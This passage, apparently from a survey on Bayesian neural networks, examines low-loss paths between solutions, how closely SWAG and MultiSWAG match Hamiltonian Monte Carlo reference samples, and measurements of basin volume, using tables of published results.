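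The table compares the worst test error, in per cent, along the straight line and along a smooth curve of this kind.

| Data and network | Endpoints | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 158-layer residual network | 5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 164-layer residual network | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 |

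On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, accuracy is no better than chance, while along the curve it stays close to that of the endpoints. The curves are not unique, since two searches between one pair of VGG-16 networks 50 units apart found curves whose bends were 29.6 units apart.

Low test error along a path between two solutions is not enough to show that a valley connects them. Garipov and colleagues point out that in some ReLU networks, shrinking all the weights towards zero doesn't change any predicted label, so any two solutions can be joined by a path through the origin. The training loss rises a great deal along that path, but it stays low along the trained curves.

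Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues independently reached the same result in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018). Their method places a chain of networks between two minima, moves each one downhill at right angles to the chain, and adds more wherever the loss between neighbours is high. They connected ten minima for each of many architectures. For the deep networks, test error along the paths rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. They concluded that minima are best seen as points on one connected manifold of low loss.

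They attribute the valleys to spare capacity. If a network has two hidden units that do different jobs, gradually swapping those jobs would cause errors along the way. With a third unit, one job can be copied to the spare, which frees the original unit to be retrained for the other job, and the swap can be completed without any error. This fits their finding that the barriers shrink as networks become wider and deeper.

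*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) extended the result from curves between two solutions to multi-dimensional low-loss regions that join many independent solutions. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports connected solutions in networks that solve physical equations, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the evidence to generative and contrastive models.

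However, "nearly constant loss" is misleading when applied to a posterior. On the curve for the 164-layer network, the regularised training loss peaks at 0.098, against 0.080 at the endpoints. Multiplied by 50,000 examples, that difference lowers the posterior density by a factor of $e^{900}$, ignoring data augmentation. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the loss falls from 0.040 at the endpoints to 0.028 along the curve, which raises the density by a factor of $e^{600}$. The density between two solutions that look connected on a loss plot may therefore be much lower or much higher than at either solution. Both methods give only an upper limit on the barrier, so a better search might find a path with a smaller drop in density.

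### Predictions within one run and between runs

Fort and colleagues asked whether networks at different points on the loss surface make different predictions. They compared networks from different training runs, and also networks sampled around a single solution, in some cases from Gaussians fitted to its recent iterates. They then took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence among five networks from each source. This measures how far their predicted probabilities are from the group's average, and is zero if all five agree exactly.

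| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints of one run | 0.153 |
| Rank-5 Gaussian fitted to one run | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian fitted to one run | 0.034 |

The two Gaussians resemble SWAG and SWAG-Diagonal, and they gave the least varied predictions of all. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SWAG because Fort and colleagues used Adam and halved the learning rate every ten epochs, which probably spread their iterates less than the SWA schedule would have. The network was also weak, with 71% accuracy. But in plots of diversity against accuracy, the advantage of independent runs grew with harder data and stronger networks.

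These results are consistent with the low-loss curves, because many different functions fit the training images equally well. Fort and colleagues built their own low-loss path and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant along it while the predictions changed. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 networks along one curve on CIFAR-100 and got an error of 21.03%, compared with 22.0% when averaging the two endpoints and 21.01% when averaging three independent networks. A valley can therefore contain very different networks, but a single SGD run covers only a short stretch of it.

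Wilson and Izmailov cite these valleys to argue that flat regions contain varied solutions that dominate the Bayesian model average. The valleys are good evidence that the solutions vary, but not that they dominate the average, because a curve has no volume and the loss along it doesn't measure the width of the valley around it.

*How Good is a Single Basin?* measured how much of a deep ensemble's benefit is available inside one basin, using the straight-line test to define a basin. All its ensembles had five members and the same training budget. In one kind, the members were snapshots taken at a constant learning rate, separated by as many epochs as a full training run. In another, the members branched off from a shared, partly trained network. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for a 20-layer residual network.

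| Data | One network | Snapshots | Shared early training | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.01 | 94.00 | 94.17 | 94.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.44 | 74.95 | 75.92 | 78.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.36 | 58.36 | 59.83 | 62.85 |

The snapshots recovered 70% of the deep ensemble's gain on CIFAR-10 but only 32% on CIFAR-100. A single basin therefore offers some useful variety, contrary to the view that it offers almost none, but several basins are still better on harder tasks.

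Training networks in one basin to imitate networks from other basins narrowed the gap. The basin therefore contains more varied networks than SGD finds there unaided. The posterior spreads over the whole basin, so the variety among SGD iterates may understate how much predictions vary under the posterior, even within one basin.

The same study tested whether independent solutions differ only in the order of their hidden units. If so, reordering the units should put all five networks in one basin. Before reordering, random weighted averages of the five networks' weights lost 72 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68 on CIFAR-100. After reordering, they still lost 15 and 41 points. The basins therefore differ in more than the order of hidden units, at least for this network and this method of reordering.

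### Rising curvature along the valleys

SGD does not drift along the valleys that connect solutions, probably because the valleys narrow away from the endpoints. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) rebuilt low-loss paths between wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the curvature along them. The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian both rose sharply away from the endpoints, even though the loss in the middle was often lower.

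Noise pushes SGD away from the narrower parts of a valley. Let $y$ be the position along a valley and $x$ the position across it, with loss $\tfrac12 g(y)x^2$. The floor is level, but random steps across the valley raise the loss more where $g$ is large and the valley is narrow, so the average downhill direction is towards the wider part. To observe this, Di Carlo and colleagues started SGD partway along a path and confined it to the path. It drifted back to the nearest endpoint, even where the loss rose on the way. The drift was faster with small batches and high learning rates, as expected if noise causes it.

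The same geometry affects posterior mass, since integrating the posterior $e^{-n g(y) x^2/2}$ over $x$ gives a mass per unit length proportional to $1/\sqrt{g(y)}$. (Di Carlo and colleagues give $1/g(y)$ for the distribution of SGD because their derivation drops a factor of one half.) If the curvature doubles in 1,000 directions between an endpoint and the middle of a path, the mass per unit length falls by a factor of $2^{500}$, or about $10^{150}$. Most of the posterior could lie in separate regions around the endpoints, much as MultiSWAG assumes, even though a low-loss path joins them.

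That conclusion is plausible but unproven. The largest eigenvalue and the trace mainly reflect the sharpest directions, while the posterior mass depends on all directions. The lower loss in the middle of the path also increases the posterior density there, which counteracts the effect of width, and the balance between loss and width may differ between the posterior and SGD. When Di Carlo and colleagues removed the constraint, SGD left the path in other directions, so a single path is a poor guide to the whole region.

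Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, found a related effect for Gaussian approximations. They fitted an independent Gaussian to each weight of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and moved in a straight line between two such posteriors. With 32 times the usual number of channels, the network at the mean kept much of its accuracy along the line, but the average over sampled networks did not, even though it was as good as the mean network at both ends.

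The accuracy gap arose because the midpoint network's layers produced much weaker outputs from their inputs, while the noise in the weights stayed the same size. Relative to the signal, the noise energy was about four times as large as at the endpoints. Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint largely closed the gap. A Gaussian's width can thus suit two solutions but be too large between them, even when the mean networks there still work. The experiment used Gaussians from variational inference, not SWAG, and covered only straight lines.

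### Curved valleys and straight Gaussians

A Gaussian's density contours are ellipsoids, so it cannot follow a curved valley. Suppose the low-loss region is a ring of radius 1 whose posterior has a standard deviation of 0.01 across the ring. A Gaussian centred at a point on the ring can extend only along the tangent. At a distance of 0.14 from that point, the tangent is one standard deviation off the ring. At 0.3 it is more than four off, and the posterior density has fallen by a factor of about 17,000. One Gaussian can therefore cover a length of about 0.28 on a ring with a circumference of 6.3. Fitting a Gaussian to the whole ring would be worse, because its mean would lie at the ring's centre, outside the low-loss region.

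*Walking on the Fiber* (2025) argues that neural-network posteriors do form a broad curved manifold instead of a single peak. It proposes learning a flexible distribution from solutions collected along the manifold, though it also finds that the covariance of these solutions gives a better local Gaussian. SWAG's Gaussian is likewise best understood as an approximation to a short piece of a valley.

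This complicates the mixture weights in MultiSWAG. If narrow stretches separate the solutions, each Gaussian represents a distinct lump of posterior mass, and it makes sense to ask how much mass each lump has. But if the mass is spread along connected valleys, the basins have no natural boundaries. Each Gaussian's share then depends on where one divides the valley, and long parts of the valley may belong to none of them.

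## Comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The shape of the loss surface is only indirect evidence of how well a method approximates the posterior. Comparing the method's predictions with those of posterior samples is a more direct test. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) provides the best posterior samples available for neural networks, but few comparisons with it include SWAG or MultiSWAG.

### How HMC samples the posterior

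HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle and the negative log posterior, $U(w) = -\log p(w \mid \mathcal D)$, as the height of the surface on which it slides. One sample takes three steps:

1. Give the particle a random momentum $m$ from a standard normal distribution, with one entry per weight.
2. Simulate its motion in many short steps. The slope of $U$ changes the momentum, and the momentum changes the weights.
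3. Accept the end point $w'$, where the momentum is $m'$, with the probability below. Otherwise, count the old weights again as the next sample.

$$\min\Bigl\{1,\ \exp\bigl(U(w) - U(w') + \tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\lVert m'\rVert^2\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

The exponent is the energy the particle has lost on the way. A real particle would keep its energy constant, so the third step only corrects the errors of the simulation. The formula uses differences in $U$, so the unknown constant in the posterior cancels. HMC has no batch noise because each short step uses the slope over the whole training set. In a long enough run, the spread of its samples matches the posterior's, whereas the spread of SWAG's iterates comes from batch noise.

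The particle must travel far enough for the new sample to be nearly independent of the old one. On a round Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, it oscillates with period $2\pi\sigma$, and after a quarter of a period its position is independent of where it started. In their 2021 study of HMC, Izmailov and colleagues therefore used a trajectory of length $\pi\sigma/2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the prior. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, one sample takes 70,248 steps, each of which is a full pass through the training data. Larger steps would need less computation, but the acceptance rate fell from 72% to 22% when the step size was ten times larger.

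### The reference samples for CIFAR-10

Izmailov and colleagues sampled the posterior of ResNet-20-FRN, a 20-layer residual network, given 40,960 of the CIFAR-10 training images. To make the posterior well defined, they trained without data augmentation and replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation (FRN). Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, whereas FRN handles each image separately. They also replaced ReLU with smooth units because this raised the acceptance rate.

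The HMC experiment used three chains from different random starts, run on 512 TPU devices, which are Google's chips for machine learning. After the first 50 samples, which were discarded, each chain contributed 240, for a total of 720. Each sample took about an hour. The whole run took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of SGD, while the deep ensemble of 50 networks it was compared with took 25,000 epochs.

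For most weights, the standard deviation across samples was also close to that of the prior, about 0.45. The data therefore constrain most individual weights only weakly, although they strongly constrain combinations of weights. A Gaussian with independent weights cannot have this shape. If it were as wide as the posterior in every weight, it would be much like the prior, whose samples are untrained networks, so it has to be far narrower to keep the loss low. SWAG has the same problem, because its low-rank part can represent combinations of weights in only about 20 directions.

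### How close other methods come

A mismatch in the weights need not matter if the predictions match. Let $\hat p$ be HMC's average prediction and $p$ that of another method. Agreement is the share of the $n$ test images on which both give the highest probability to the same class. Total variation also takes the probabilities into account:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\sum_{y}\bigl|\hat p(y \mid x_i) - p(y \mid x_i)\bigr| .$$

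If HMC assigns two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another method assigns them 0.9 and 0.1, both methods predict the same class, but the total variation distance between their predictions is 0.3.

The table gives the main results. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five intensities. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two and indicates the best match one could expect. The variational Gaussian has an independent variance for each weight and minimises the KL divergence to the posterior. The last two rows are stochastic-gradient samplers. The plain one adds noise to SGD, and the cyclical one also uses momentum and a learning rate that rises and falls.

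| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Total variation | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 | 0.133 |
| One SGD network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 | 0.334 |
| Variational Gaussian | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 | 0.220 |
| Plain sampler | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 | 0.214 |
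| Cyclical sampler | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 | 0.194 |

In total variation on clean images, the deep ensemble closes about 65% of the gap between one SGD network and the HMC benchmark, while the cyclical sampler closes 78%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian model average better than some methods usually accepted as Bayesian. Their results support this for the variational Gaussian. They also say the ensemble is closer to HMC than the plain sampler in total variation on clean images, but their figures show the reverse, with 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.110 for the sampler.

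Part of the gap between the ensemble and HMC may arise because they target different posteriors. Izmailov and colleagues tuned each method separately, and the weight decay they chose for SGD corresponds to a prior variance of 1/10, half the value they used for HMC. The effect is probably small, since HMC's performance changed little over a wide range of prior variances.

This comparison does not include SWAG. The study includes SWAG only on five small regression data sets, with a network of one hidden layer and 50 units, and takes the SWAG results from an earlier paper. HMC usually had the lower test error and the better log-likelihood. On the Boston housing data, SWAG had a slightly lower error but a much worse log-likelihood, which suggests that its mean predictions were good but its uncertainty estimates were poor. These test scores don't measure how closely SWAG's predictions match HMC's.

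### What a single chain covers

HMC is a useful reference only if its chains explore the posterior well. Izmailov and colleagues checked this with a standard diagnostic, $\hat R$, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. For three long chains,

$$\hat R \approx 1 + \tfrac43\, b ,$$

where $b$ is the variance of the chains' averages divided by the variance within a chain. A value near 1 means that each chain covers about the same range as all of them together.

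On the test sets, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. It was also low for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different parts of the weight space. Some of this difference is harmless, since a chain can predict correctly without visiting every reordered copy of the same network.

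A single HMC chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, yet it produced networks with very different predictions. For a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. From this good mixing in predictions, Izmailov and colleagues infer that the posterior contains connected regions with many different functions, a stronger form of mode connectivity than low-loss curves suggest. In a plane through the 1st, 51st and 101st samples of one chain, they appeared to lie on separate peaks, although the chain had moved from one to the next. MultiSWAG's Gaussians may likewise sit in different parts of one connected region, as the low-loss curves already suggested.

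The evidence for good mixing is weaker than the share of values below 1.1 suggests. That threshold allows the standard deviation of the chains' averages to be up to 27% of the standard deviation within a chain, which can itself be large. On some test images, some HMC samples gave nearly all the probability to the correct label while others gave nearly all of it to a wrong one.

The total variation of 0.074 between chains is also too large to be ordinary sampling noise. If the samples were independent, noise would produce a total variation of about 0.03 on an image where the samples split evenly between two labels, and almost none on the many images where they all agree. Either successive samples are strongly correlated, or the chains cover somewhat different parts of the posterior. A method with a total variation of 0.10 from HMC is therefore not much further from the reference than the HMC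 chains are from each other.

### HMC on corrupted images

HMC had the best accuracy on clean images, but on corrupted ones its average over 720 networks was no better than a single SGD network (70.9% against 71.0%). The deep ensemble reached 77.0%.

Izmailov and colleagues attribute HMC's weaker performance on damaged images to the quality of the individual samples. As with any high-dimensional distribution, typical samples lie away from the peak, so each one fits the training data less well than an SGD solution does. Averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on damaged ones. They reproduced the effect with a small network on handwritten digits. With heavy noise added to the test images, an SGD network classified almost 60% correctly and a single HMC sample only about 20%. Samples from a much sharper version of the posterior, which concentrates on solutions like those of SGD, matched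 the SGD network's accuracy.

Good accuracy on corrupted images is therefore poor evidence that a method approximates the posterior faithfully, and may even be a sign that it doesn't. This applies to MultiSWAG's scores too. HMC's weakness is specific to this kind of shift. HMC was better than the deep ensemble at recognising images from a different data set, slightly so for CIFAR-100 and clearly so for house numbers.

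### Early comparisons and the NeurIPS competition

Wilson and Izmailov had already compared approximations with HMC on a regression problem with one input. They combined 200 HMC chains into a reference and found that a deep ensemble came closer to it than a variational Gaussian in a single basin did. The Gaussian was overconfident in the gaps between clusters of training points, where functions that fit the data can differ most. This supports their case for covering several basins, but it is not direct evidence about SWAG, which they left out of the comparison.

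Teams in a NeurIPS 2021 competition then tried to match HMC's predictions. The light track used CIFAR-10, and the extended track added retinal photographs, other medical images and regression problems with gaps in the training data. The organisers prescribed the network for each task so that teams could not win by using a better architecture.

*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the competition drew hundreds of submissions and that all the winning entries used approximations with several modes. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) say in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* that an early version of their method, IVON, won both tracks. IVON is an optimiser that uses variational inference to learn a variance for each weight during training. The winning entry, Multi-IVON, mixed the Gaussians from several independent runs.

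Multi-IVON has the same overall structure as MultiSWAG, a mixture of one Gaussian per training run. Its competition win is good evidence for that structure, but not for SWAG's way of estimating each Gaussian. IVON minimises a measure of mismatch with the posterior, while SWAG takes its widths from the scatter of SGD iterates. The winners may also have differed from the other teams in tuning and effort, so the result can't be attributed to the number of modes alone. Shen and colleagues expect further gains from learning the mixture weights.

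### SWAG and MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) has the fullest comparison that includes both SWAG and MultiSWAG. They trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the total variation from the HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues, on clean images and at three levels of corruption.

SWAG came closer to HMC than the deep ensemble did, although SWAG covers only one basin. IVON and Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units to vary its predictions, also came closer than the ensemble. Mixing several runs of each method improved its match to HMC. Multi-IVON was closest at every level of corruption, and MultiSWAG was a close second. An ordinary single network was furthest away. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that a good approximation within each basin matters most, and that covering several basins improves it further.

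This is the strongest evidence that MultiSWAG approximates the posterior. It shows that SWAG's Gaussians add something that a set of single points lacks, even though their shape has little theoretical support. But it concerns only predictions, and Seligmann and colleagues note that closely matching HMC's predictions does not allow definite conclusions about the weights. HMC also classifies corrupted images poorly, so matching it closely on those images does not mean classifying them well.

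### The same methods under real shifts

Seligmann and colleagues also tested the methods on six data sets from WILDS, a collection in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that arise in practice. The images include animals photographed by cameras in new locations, satellite pictures from later years and cells from new laboratory batches. The texts include online comments and product reviews by new reviewers. In five of the six tasks, they fine-tuned a pretrained network.

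They used a signed ECE, which leaves out the absolute value, to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A negative result means that confidence exceeds accuracy overall.

On the image classification tasks, mixtures were more accurate than single-basin methods, and MultiSWAG was among the best. Most of the gain came from combining several runs, and replacing single points with SWAG Gaussians added only a little. MultiSWAG was more overconfident than the deep ensemble, even though one SWAG Gaussian was better calibrated than one ordinary network.

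On the two text tasks, which used only one type of network, mixtures brought almost no benefit. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that all the runs ended in the same basin because they started from the same pretrained network. If so, MultiSWAG placed several overlapping Gaussians in one basin. The usual justification for MultiSWAG depends on independent random starts, which fine-tuning a large pretrained model does not provide. But the image networks also shared a pretrained start, except in their last layers, and combining them still helped, so a shared start cannot be the whole explanation.

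### A regression benchmark where SWAG is too narrow

Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, reached a much less favourable result for SWAG. They used four artificial regression problems with known true functions, and networks with 2,651 to 20,501 weights. For each problem they generated 500 training sets to measure what they called marginal coverage, which is how often a method's 95% intervals contained the correct value. They tried ten learning rates for most methods, and the table gives the coverage closest to the target of 0.95 for SWAG and for a deep ensemble of 200 networks.

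| Problem | SWAG | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test inputs in the same range as the training inputs | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 2. Gap in the training inputs | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 3. Gap containing two training points | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 4. Gaps, and test inputs beyond the training range | 0.54 | 0.41 |

SWAG's mean prediction explained 99% of the variance in the test data on the first problem, so its low coverage comes from intervals that are too narrow. If the errors were Gaussian and centred on zero, a coverage of 0.20 would mean intervals about eight times too narrow. On the fourth problem, the deep ensemble did worse than SWAG, so covering several basins does not guarantee good intervals.

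Staber and Da Veiga also ran three HMC chains for each training set and measured each method's distance from HMC with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. Deep ensembles were the closest to HMC overall, in both weights and predictions. On the first problem, SWAG's predictions were also among the closest to HMC's, despite its poor coverage. This is probably because the discrepancy depends heavily on where predictions are centred. If HMC's spread is small, a method with the right centre and almost no spread can still score well.

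A third measure, the kernelised Stein discrepancy, needs only the gradient of the log posterior and no HMC samples. SWAG and deep ensembles had the lowest (best) values on the first problem, so this measure also failed to detect SWAG's narrow intervals. Near an isolated peak, the gradient doesn't depend on how much mass the peak holds. Wrong mixture weights therefore barely change the discrepancy, and it can't be used to check whether MultiSWAG is right to weight its basins equally.

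### Why the rankings disagree

The comparisons put the same methods in different orders.

| Comparison | Task | Closest to HMC | Further from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Izmailov | Regression with one input | Deep ensemble | Variational Gaussian |
| Izmailov and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Cyclical sampler | Deep ensemble, then variational Gaussian |
| Seligmann and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Multi-IVON, then MultiSWAG | SWAG and IVON, then deep ensemble |
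| Staber and Da Veiga | Artificial regression | Deep ensemble | SWAG |

Tuning and training explain part of the disagreement. Izmailov and colleagues found that a variational Gaussian was further from HMC than a deep ensemble was, while Seligmann and colleagues found that IVON was closer than the ensemble. Both variational methods fit an independent Gaussian to each weight, and both studies used the same kind of network and the same reference samples, so the difference must come largely from how well each group fitted the Gaussian and trained the ensemble. Such rankings compare particular implementations and don't establish how well each type of approximation can do at its best.

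The learning rate may explain SWAG's poor results in the regression benchmark. Staber and Da Veiga tried rates from 0.0000001 to 0.00001 for SWAG, but from 0.0001 to 0.1 for the networks in the ensemble. In theory, the variance of SWAG's Gaussian is proportional to the learning rate, so a higher rate might have widened its intervals. On the first problem, coverage varied with the rate, from 0.03 where the fit was best to 0.20 at another setting.

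The measures also test different things. Izmailov and colleagues found that deep ensembles are more confident than HMC on CIFAR-10, so a method can reduce the total variation by making less confident predictions, whether or not its samples resemble the posterior. In the earlier example, where HMC gives 0.6 and 0.4 and the ensemble gives 0.9 and 0.1, a method that gives 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the total variation from 0.3 to 0.1 without changing the predicted class. This may help SWAG on CIFAR-10. Coverage in regression is a stricter test because the spread must be the right size at each input.

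The tasks also differ. A classifier can be close to HMC on most images simply because every method is confident and correct on them. In regression, the hard cases are gaps in the training data, where a Gaussian around one solution has to produce a wide range of functions. SWAG could therefore approximate HMC quite well on CIFAR-10 and still be far too certain in regression.

### Regions that no chain has found

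All these rankings assume that the HMC samples represent the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues concede that this is impossible to guarantee, because a region that the chains never reach could hold most of the posterior mass. The usual diagnostics cannot detect such a region, since they compare the chains only with each other.

The regions that the chains did find are also in doubt. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge criticism that the predictions of different chains agree too little for the samples to represent the posterior faithfully. The agreement of 94.0% supports this concern, because a single chain and the other two disagree on 6% of test images, while their average prediction is wrong on only about 10%.

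A chain can also look settled long before it is. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) sampled the posteriors of small fully connected networks that had to tell cars from planes. With up to five hidden layers, the samplers settled as expected. With six or more, the training and test losses stayed on a plateau that looked like equilibrium, then dropped suddenly to a lower level. Four different samplers reached the same final level. The plateau lasted a few hundred epochs with an advanced form of HMC but up to millions of updates with other samplers, so an experiment could easily end before the drop. In their runs, no chain returned to the plateau.

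Izmailov and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by testing whether performance still changed as they discarded more of the early samples. They saw no trend on the film reviews, and a slow improvement on CIFAR-10 that levelled off after about 50 samples. But a chain stuck on a plateau would pass the same test. Their CIFAR-10 network has 20 layers, but it also has shortcut connections between layers, and Baglioni and colleagues used a sharpened posterior and a squared loss. The false equilibrium is a reason for caution about the CIFAR-10 samples, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

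The most serious possibility for MultiSWAG is that it and HMC make the same error. Both HMC and SGD start from random weights and use the gradient of the loss, so both may tend to reach the same regions and miss the same others. A close match between MultiSWAG and HMC would then show that MultiSWAG represents the part of the posterior that is easy to reach from a random start, which may or may not contain most of its mass.

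## Measurements of basin volume and of which basins training reaches

Suppose solutions of one kind hold 60% of the posterior mass, but only 10% of training runs end in them. The probability that none of five runs ends in one is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. With more runs, some will eventually end in these solutions, but if the mixture weights are equal, their share of the average approaches 10% rather than 60% as runs are added.

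The correction weights each run by the posterior mass of its kind of solution, divided by the probability that training reaches that kind. A run that ends in the first kind gets a weight of $0.6/0.1 = 6$, and any other run gets $0.4/0.9 \approx 0.44$. In ten typical runs, one is of the first kind and the other nine have a total weight of 4, so the first kind's share becomes $6/(6+4) = 0.6$, which matches its posterior mass. Because the weights are uneven, 100 runs corrected this way are worth only about 26 independent draws from the posterior.

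Measuring how often training ends in a given basin requires several runs that end there, which almost never happens with large networks. The basin's posterior mass is just as hard to measure, because the Laplace estimate of it is very sensitive to small errors in the basin's width.

The correction would be unnecessary if training sampled the posterior. Smith and Le show that a posterior sample lands in each minimum with probability proportional to its evidence. SGD does not sample the posterior, because its gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) points out that even with ideal noise, the sampler would take unrealistically long to converge to the posterior. We therefore have to measure how closely the probability that training reaches a minimum matches that minimum's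 posterior probability.

### Permuted copies and distinct functions

An ensemble does not have to reach the copies of a basin that come from reordering hidden units. A layer with $n$ hidden units has $n!$ orderings, so a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each has about $10^{5279}$ copies of every solution.

*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2023) proves that the posterior is a balanced mixture over permuted copies of each solution, because neither the likelihood nor weight decay depends on the order of the units. If a solution's total mass $m$ is spread evenly over $N$ copies that all predict $p$, the solution contributes $N \cdot (m/N) \cdot p = mp$ to the Bayesian model average. A single copy with mixture weight $m$ contributes the same amount, so leaving out the other copies does not change the average.

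The number of separate copies can still affect the correct mixture weights. If a basin is so broad that it contains two orderings of the same units, it has half as many separate copies as a basin that contains only one ordering. Comparing the mass of one copy of each would overstate the broad basin's relative weight by a factor of two.

In networks with spare units, the permuted copies may be connected. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) shows how one hidden unit can be divided among several. For example, a ReLU unit with incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $b$ can be split with an unused unit whose weights are zero. The first unit then has weights $(\sqrt{\rho}\,a, \sqrt{\rho}\,b)$ and the second has $(\sqrt{1-\rho}\,a, \sqrt{1-\rho}\,b)$. The combined output and the sum of squared weights are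 the same for every $\rho$ between 0 and 1, so the posterior density is too. As $\rho$ goes from 1 to 0, the two units swap places, and the network moves from one permuted copy to another without changing the posterior density.

Coverage therefore has to be counted in functions, and independent training runs learn very different ones. Laurent and colleagues compared the predictions of 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and found no sign that any two had learned nearly the same function. These networks form 499,500 pairs, so the absence of a close match suggests that training can reach at least roughly 100,000 clearly different functions. This makes ensembles more varied, but it also means that nobody can estimate the probability of reaching one of these functions by counting runs.

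An approximation can omit permuted copies without loss, but it can't safely ignore every flat direction of the likelihood. Along such a direction, the posterior spreads as far as the prior allows. Kobialka and colleagues find that these directions become more common as networks grow, which explains why the posterior of a single weight can look just like its prior. A direction that is flat on the training inputs may still change the predictions on new inputs, and an uncertainty estimate should include that variation.

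Laurent and colleagues also compared SWAG and MultiSWAG with a reference "posterior" for CIFAR-100, which consisted of 1,000 independently trained networks. After they removed the symmetries, the maximum mean discrepancy from this reference was 7.2 for SWAG, 5.4 for MultiSWAG and zero for a deep ensemble. A deep ensemble is a smaller sample of independently trained networks, so it matches the reference by construction. Treating the reference as the posterior assumes that the basins training reaches are representative, so the comparison can't test whether they are.

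### Volumes of good and bad minima

Early volume measurements compared solutions that training finds with solutions it avoids. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) made bad solutions by "poisoning" the loss with a term that rewards wrong answers on extra images, so that the network fits its training set but fails on new data. An ordinary ResNet-18 and a poisoned one both classified every training image in the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) dataset correctly, but their test accuracies were 97.1% and 28.2%.

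They then measured the volume of each basin, which they defined as the region around the solution where the loss stays below 0.1:

1. Pick a random direction.
2. Move away from the solution in that direction until the loss reaches 0.1, and record the distance $r$.
3. Repeat for 3,000 directions.
4. Estimate the volume as $V = \omega_d\,\mathbb{E}[r^d]$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $\omega_d$ the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions.

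The good basins were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than the bad ones. A small difference in width can produce a ratio this large when there are many dimensions. In a network with 270,000 weights, the size of one that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a basin that is 9% wider in every direction has that much more volume.

The result gives limited support to the idea that the basins SGD finds are representative, since the solutions SGD avoids each seem to have little volume. Huang and colleagues also trained one architecture with 13 optimisers, including two that did not use gradients, and all the trained networks generalised well. This suggests that the loss surface matters more for generalisation than the choice of optimiser.

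But these volumes are for single basins, and there may be far more bad basins than good ones. The SVHN test set has 26,032 images in ten classes, so it can be labeled in $10^{26{,}032}$ ways, nearly all of them bad. An advantage of 10,000 orders of magnitude per basin might not make up for that many bad alternatives. The measure also counts every point below the cutoff equally, but with 50,000 training examples the posterior density at a loss of 0.001 is $e^{4450}$ times the density at 0.09. The comparison also does not show how much two ordinary solutions differ in mass, which is the most important limitation for MultiSWAG.

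### Why the volume estimates are too small

The method of Huang and colleagues counts only the points that a straight line from the solution can reach without crossing the cutoff. This part of the basin is called star-convex. If the basin is a curved valley, the straight lines soon cross the cutoff. Fan and colleagues point out that the method always underestimates the basin's true volume, which is often infinite because of the rescaling symmetry.

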